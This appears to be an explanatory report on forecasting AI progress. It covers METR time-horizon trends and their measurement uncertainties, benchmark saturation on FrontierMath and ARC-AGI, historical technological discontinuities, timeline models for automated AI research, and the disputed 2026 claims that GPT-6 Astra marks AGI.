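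When all the small models score zero, a forecaster has no trend to extend, so researchers have looked for other signals. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which measures very low success rates by letting a model try a problem until it succeeds. This takes a lot of compute, since a model with a 0.1% success rate needs 1,000 attempts on average. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear in smaller models. They measured how the point at which it appears depends on the number of extra examples, then extrapolated to the handful of examples a model would normally see in its instructions.

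Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models hints by showing them part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model influence their choice of words. With enough help, even weak models scored above zero, and the scores rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. The team fitted one S-shaped curve to all these results and used it to predict how a larger model would score with no help.

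In one experiment, researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict how well a model with 1,000 times as much training compute would do on school mathematics problems. The larger model got 25.9% right. A forecast that used the small models' scores both with and without hints was within three percentage points of that result, while a curve fitted only to their scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks the researchers reported, using the scores with hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

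This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are predictable, but the conditions were favorable. The method needs a worked solution to every problem, which a safety team may not have for the dangerous tasks it cares about. The main results also leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero. Chance also matters, as it did for the Pythia models. In the school mathematics experiment, the average error was 3.3 points when the team used several training runs for most model sizes, but 10.2 points when it used only the original run for each size.

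### Floors and ceilings in benchmarks

Scores on whole benchmarks can also stay flat for years and then rise quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in trials, but models such as GPT-4 solved almost none, according to IntuitionLabs. In spring 2025 the best models still scored below 5%. A system from Poetiq reached 54% that December, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later scored between 69% and 75%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that scores on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% or 99.9% that September, depending on the software around the model.

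Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark went from almost unsolved to almost solved in 14 months. The launch score in the table comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The rest are OpenAI's figures, which Vellum reproduces.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
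|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | About 5% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | 2 |

The two versions are not exactly comparable. Version 2, released in June 2026, has 43 problems in Tier 4, according to systems-analysis.ru, while the original had 48. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI couldn't see, though the difference could be due to chance.

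Steady progress can produce this kind of rise. At 5%, a model solves one problem for every 19 it fails, and at 97.6% it solves about 40 for every one it fails. Its odds of success have grown about 760-fold, or between nine and ten doublings. If the odds had doubled about every month and a half, the score would have risen from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46%, 63%, 77%, 87%, 93% and 96%. Progress on this S-shaped curve looks slow at both ends and sudden in the middle, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

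A score near zero therefore gives a forecaster very little information. A model that fails all 48 problems could still have a true success rate of up to about 3/48, or 6%, by the formula for failure-free driving. Each problem is worth more than two percentage points, so when scores are near 100%, one wrong answer in the key could change which model is ahead.

The test's designers also influence how sudden the rise looks. They usually want problems that current models can't solve, so scores on a new benchmark start near zero. If the problems are all about equally hard, one better model may solve most of them at once, whereas scores rise more gradually if the problems range from easy to very hard.

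Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tries to get around floors and ceilings by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Methods of this kind give each model an ability a and each test a difficulty d and a steepness k, and assume that the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(a−d)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose that k is 1 and that two tests have difficulties of 0 and 4:

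| Model's ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy test barely distinguishes the two strongest models, and the hard test is almost as bad at distinguishing the two weakest, even though the models in each pair differ by two points in ability. The tests can be linked this way only if some models have useful scores on both.

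An index still needs new, harder tests as models improve. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index, but a single score doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are, and it leaves out any ability the benchmarks don't test. METR's time horizon has no fixed ceiling either, because researchers can keep adding longer tasks.

### Sudden progress in other technologies

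AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examines how often progress in other technologies has jumped suddenly. It covers 38 trends, including the size of ships, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. To find possible cases, AI Impacts asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes, collecting about ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019).

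The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600, had been rising by two a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so they would count it as a 95-year jump. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

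*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, including the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight, from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight, a jump that AI Impacts put at about 7,000 years of progress.

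Twelve of AI Impacts' 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, they treat this rate as roughly an upper bound for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve seemed to have had big jumps, and Sempere guessed that about a third of those, or four of the 50 (8%), would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

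Sempere made those judgments quickly, mostly from reading Wikipedia, but AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere had classed seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts found jumps in only three. That roughly supports the guess of one third, though the sample is very small.

The size of a jump also depends on what the researchers measured and which trend they assumed. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the same period, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating toward a limit, as the data on warships suggested.

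Measuring jumps in years makes them harder to find where progress is already fast. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so a ten-year jump would take 33 doublings at once, a factor of about ten billion. A model with a time horizon 100 times longer than the trend predicted would be only two years ahead. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no ten-year jumps, but two trends are weak evidence that AI won't surprise people. One commenter on Sempere's post objected that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight, and that it matters more whether a change is sudden for the people who have to respond to it.

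Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should reconsider the slope of the trend as well as its current level.

Steady trends can also produce a jump when they cross a threshold. Airplanes became faster and flew farther after 1903, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Ballistic missiles caused a similar jump in the speed record for delivering weapons across the Atlantic in 1957, because a missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to get that far. Grace points out that someone who followed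 the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump.

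## Forecasting from METR's time horizons

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. A model with a *time horizon* of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The model usually finishes much faster than the person, so its time horizon is not how long it can work on its own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But to get a date from the test, a forecaster has to choose several thresholds, most of which are easy to miss on METR's graph.

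### How the measurement works

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly from software work. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from about a minute to 30 hours. For example, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

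The measurement has five steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. If it has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates the length.
2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
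4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve. It is equivalent to saying that a model's odds of success, on a task that takes a person time t, are

(h/t)^β

where h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even. If β is 0.86, the model has an 88% chance at a task a tenth as long as its horizon and a 12% chance at one ten times as long.

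A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

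### How well the trend predicted 2026

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024. The models released since then fitted a doubling time of about four months, but there were only about half a dozen.

A forecaster in March 2025 could have extended either trend. The table starts both from one hour in that month and compares them with what METR later measured:

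| Date | Model | Measured horizon | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 4 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public model | 27 hours | 7.2 hours | 32 hours |

The seven-month trend was too low every time, and by November 2026 it was too low by a factor of almost four. It would have reached 27 hours only around the end of 2027, a 33-month wait that was about 13 months too long. The four-month trend did much better. METR's data already showed this faster trend in 2025, but its headline forecast used the longer record, as most statisticians would have advised with so few recent models.

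Some people overestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled having found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing and having thought that horizons might reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. The post estimated the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

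The measured horizons in the table also come from three different sets of tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original result took people eight hours or less, so in January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set with more long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that even this set, which has about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours, was "nearly saturated" by February. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and in May it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues that also gave the 3.6-month doubling time. They used new, harder tasks whose answers METR can still check.

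### Scoring Cotra's forecasts

The change of tasks makes even an exact numerical forecast hard to judge. Cotra's January 2026 forecast was 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went a little above it because recent growth looked faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40, well below the 100 hours or more that Cotra guessed in March.

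The March guess is close to what the faster trend gives. Starting from 12 hours in February, three doublings of 3.6 months each lead to 96 hours at the end of December. Cotra was also impressed by the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks in the set that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median and far below the revised one. Taken at face value, the figure means Cotra replaced a good forecast with a bad one. But if horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 68 hours by November. Either 12 hours was too high, or the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or the best public models fell behind the trend.

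Some evidence suggests that 12 hours was too high. In March, METR reanalysed Opus 4.6's result to allow for errors in the human times and got about seven and a half hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks brought it down to five hours and 20 minutes. Nine months of growth from that figure gives 30 hours, close to the November result. The match may be luck, since METR warned readers not to put much weight on the adjusted numbers.

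To score Cotra fairly, we have to convert between the two sets of tasks. If Opus 4.6 got five hours on the new tasks and 12 on the old ones, then 27 hours on the new scale would be about 65 on the old one. That is above the January range but below the March guess, so both forecasts would miss. Cotra foresaw part of this problem in March, doubting that METR could make similar tasks long enough to measure the best models through December. Cotra specified a quantity and a date, but also needed to specify which version of the test would resolve the forecast.

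### Errors that move the level and errors that move the slope

Any one model's time horizon is very uncertain. METR estimated Opus 4.5's at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the original paper's main authors advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last (METR, 2026). The doubling time is better established, because the measured horizons range from seconds to hours, and a twofold error in one of them barely changes the slope of the trend.

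ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this in November. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even if only one person finished the task or nobody did. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves moved much more:

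- Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every estimate of how long humans take on the tasks is too long by a factor of 2.3, every time horizon is too long by the same factor, and the doubling time doesn't change. A forecast date then moves later by log2(2.3), or 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the recent pace and eight at the old one.

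An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the graph shows. Other errors have the opposite effect. METR had to estimate the lengths of most of its longest tasks, and it found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which would exaggerate the latest horizons and make growth look faster than it is.

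The shape of the logistic curve can also distort the time horizon. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which pushes up the 50% point. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

These checks can't settle whether growth will stay exponential. METR's exponential trend fitted the original data very closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that this is strong evidence of exponential growth. METR found that an exponential fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It considered a curve that levels off a poor choice, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would have greatly changed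 the estimated ceiling.

### Which success rate

METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, but someone who wants to hand over work to an AI usually needs a higher one. In the 2025 results, horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that they grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 213 days versus 212 days at 50%. A stricter success rate therefore delays the forecast by a roughly fixed number of doublings.

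METR's formula gives the size of the delay. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the horizon shrinks by a factor of 4^(1/β), which equals five when β is 0.86. The same β gives the other rows:

| Required success rate | Horizon is shorter by a factor of | Delay with seven-month doubling | Delay with 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 13 | 26 months | 13 months |
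| 99% | about 200 | 54 months | 28 months |

The last row is only an illustration. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The factor also varies between models. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about an hour and ten minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon, though part of that gap comes from the flattened curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Correcting for this moves the forecast dates by only about a year.

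Some choices of success rate change the slope as well. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with METR's human testers instead of with a fixed rate. It finds that the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the testers doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. By this measure, models would match people at every length in about 2026 or 2027. The testers succeeded in only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at METR's main set of longer tasks, but METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, which makes the comparison less fair.

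### Which tasks and which people

A time horizon applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and programming were roughly similar and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. If both groups of horizons double every 3.6 months, the computer-operation horizons are about 19 to 24 months behind. One of METR's researchers estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

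The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. When it timed tasks from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A model with a 27-hour horizon based on contractors' times would have a horizon of 1.5 to about 5 hours based on maintainers' times.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is much larger than this. Naam used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to extend METR's trend to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI for research put the real horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI, 133 times shorter, and about nine minutes for Google, 177 times shorter.

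Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement was 27 hours at *50%* success. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as it was in 2025, it is about five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. A 27-fold gap is still nearly five doublings, or 17 months at the recent pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, which would matter more for a forecast because it concerns the growth rate. But this is only four months of data from one company, and the tasks that staff give to AI probably get harder as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

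### Judgment and very long tasks

METR marks most of its tasks automatically, and companies can train models intensively on such tasks because a program can check the results. The November update therefore added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review. The 27-hour horizon doesn't cover tasks that are hard to score, although Kinniment and colleagues say models are improving on them.

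Epoch AI ran a test closer to actual research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. A test of one technique is a weak guide to research in general, but this is not the kind of result one would expect from models with a long horizon on checkable tasks.

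Cotra raises a different problem, which could bring the dates forward. A person debugging one failing test can't usefully share the job, because each step depends on the last. But people can divide a month-long software project into parts, and a project that takes years of work nearly always goes to a team. Cotra wonders whether many very long tasks are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. METR already applies this reasoning to simple cases, and counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks.

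If the extreme form of Cotra's suspicion is right, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Software teams also benefit when everyone understands the whole project. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large *team* would need, which would be shorter for work that divides more easily.

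### From 27 hours to automated research

METR's original forecast used a threshold of 167 hours, the working hours in a month, and predicted that models would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. Nobody has shown that a month is the right threshold for automating research. With the formula from the start of the report, the wait from 27 hours in November 2026 is:

| Horizon needed | With 3.6-month doubling | With seven-month doubling |
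|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 5.6 months (May 2027) | 11 months (October 2027) |
| 167 hours | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 1,670 hours | 21 months (late summer 2028) | 42 months (spring 2030) |

Even if growth immediately returned to its old pace, models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, before METR's original range began. The choice of threshold now matters more than the choice of trend. At the recent pace, models would reach the one-month horizon in nine and a half months, and a horizon ten times longer would take another 12 months. At the old pace, the one-month horizon would take 18 months and the longer one another 23. A model with a 167-hour horizon at 50% success would still fail half of the month-long tasks, and a company would have to check all of them to find the failures.

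The dates also assume that every doubling takes the same time, but there is a reasonable argument that doublings will get faster. An AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no upper limit on the length of its tasks. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so growth would have to accelerate at some point. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and the forecast requires ten doublings, from 27 hours to about 14 years of work. The wait is 23 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 36 months if they all take the same time, and 57 months if each takes 10% longer. The past data can hardly distinguish these three cases.

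### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model that turns the trend into dates for milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over all of an AI company's programming. Users have to decide how long a time horizon an Automated Coder requires and how much harder each doubling is than the last. METR pointed out in a January 2026 note on limitations that the second choice alone could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050.

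In its November 2026 update the group concentrated on a later milestone and mostly used other trends. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the "Superhuman AI Researcher". This arrives roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Predicted date |
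|---|---|
| Extend the growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match current progress | February 2027 |

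The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of them depend on the same few months of fast progress, much of it at one company. The full model also gives a later date if it must match the slower progress of May 2026.

Even the group's earliest forecast moved about a year earlier in less than three months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest arrival of anyone in the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of existing before 2029. By November 10, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

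The main cause was a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A result so unlikely under the model is a reason to distrust the model and to be careful with the new estimate. The group looked for mistakes in the model without reaching a firm conclusion. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up, including the part not due to AI, was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

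The new forecast will also be hard to score. No company is likely to dismiss its human researchers to test whether it prefers AI researchers, and no leading company still has a team of experts working without AI for the AI researchers to beat. An outsider could check whether an AI had reached a horizon of 167 hours on a named set of tasks, but would have to rely on the companies' judgment to tell whether the Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived.

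## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he told reporters, "I think we're there".

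This was an opinion, not a formal declaration by the company. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Journalists did not always distinguish Brockman's opinion from the company's position. Fried's headline attributes his closing words to OpenAI, and in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI.

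In an interview recorded before the launch, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Thompson (2026), *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). But according to a Chinese summary of the interview (卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*), he was unsure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

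Other OpenAI executives thought the company had not yet reached AGI. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that in late August the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not fully there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI had already built Astra by then and was holding it back for safety tests, so the three men were probably judging much the same technology by different standards. Nobody outside OpenAI can check Chen's figure, because he didn't specify what the other 20% is. Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

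Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he responded to the launch the following weekend with a post on X saying that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Another 400,000 were on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second such declaration of the year. Between the two, on an earnings call in August, he made the narrower claim that AGI existed for many tasks and then called the milestone meaningless, according to 钛媒体.

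### What changed afterwards

Financial markets offer little evidence about the effect of these claims. OpenAI was still a private company, so it had no public share price. Closing figures published with Duprey's article show the Nasdaq 100 up 0.24% and the S&P 500 down 0.10%, but investors had known about Astra since at least early August, and whole indexes are a crude measure of one announcement's effect. 钛媒体 writes that AGI announcements tend to lift leading AI companies and their suppliers, but gives no figures. Testing this would require comparing Nvidia's shares with those of other chipmakers just after Huang's post.

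The claims had no apparent legal effect. Constantin explains that government review before release was voluntary in the United States, and that the European Commission could evaluate a model only once it was on the market. Neither arrangement depended on whether anyone called Astra AGI. Microsoft also lost nothing from Brockman's words, because it and OpenAI had already removed the AGI trigger from their contract.

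OpenAI did restrict Astra, but because it had found before the launch that the model reached the "critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety policy. It delayed the release to do more tests, gave the model to a limited set of organizations first and kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI took these steps because of a threshold for one dangerous ability, and apparently changed nothing in response to the supposed arrival of AGI.

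In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. If Brockman is right, no rival can now build AGI before OpenAI, and the promise has lapsed. The promise still applies if Altman is right that OpenAI isn't quite there, and a rival with a model as good as Astra might qualify.

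### One model and several definitions

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. These five definitions give very different answers, with the easiest to meet at the top:

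| Definition | What it requires | Whether Astra meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Doing many kinds of task without specific training | Yes, as earlier language models did |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | At least matching the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Plausibly |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
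| Marcus and Brundage | Completing at least eight of ten difficult tasks | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | 100% across ten mental abilities | Probably not |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes him as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language". By this definition, AGI arrived several years before Brockman's announcement.

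Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework modelled partly on the levels of driving automation, also separates generality from performance. It rates a general system "Emerging" if it is at least as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th, with two levels above that. It rated ChatGPT as Emerging and described Competent as closest to what many people had meant by AGI. The framework doesn't fix a list of tasks, so forecasters have the same problem as with the driving levels, which are exactly defined but have no test for assigning them. Astra is far above the median skilled adult in mathematics. The available scores don't show whether it reaches the median in office work, because a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled people would do.

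OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The word "outperform" is also unclear. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, but faster. An employer might well say Astra outperforms him, but Goertzel thinks it lacks a creative spark. Whether a system qualifies also depends on whether "most" work includes physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying.

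The critic Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks include following a new film well enough to explain the characters' motives, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Another is to turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check.

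Astra has done some work of that last kind. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measures progress toward AGI as a percentage. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. If Astra can't store them either, it can't score more than 90%, however good it becomes at mathematics. The score can record partial progress, though others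 could reasonably weight the ten areas differently.

### The software around the model

Brockman promoted Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games played on a 64-by-64 grid with a few keys. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which works with any company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Brockman wrote that the test "is now saturated", which is true only of the 99.9% score.

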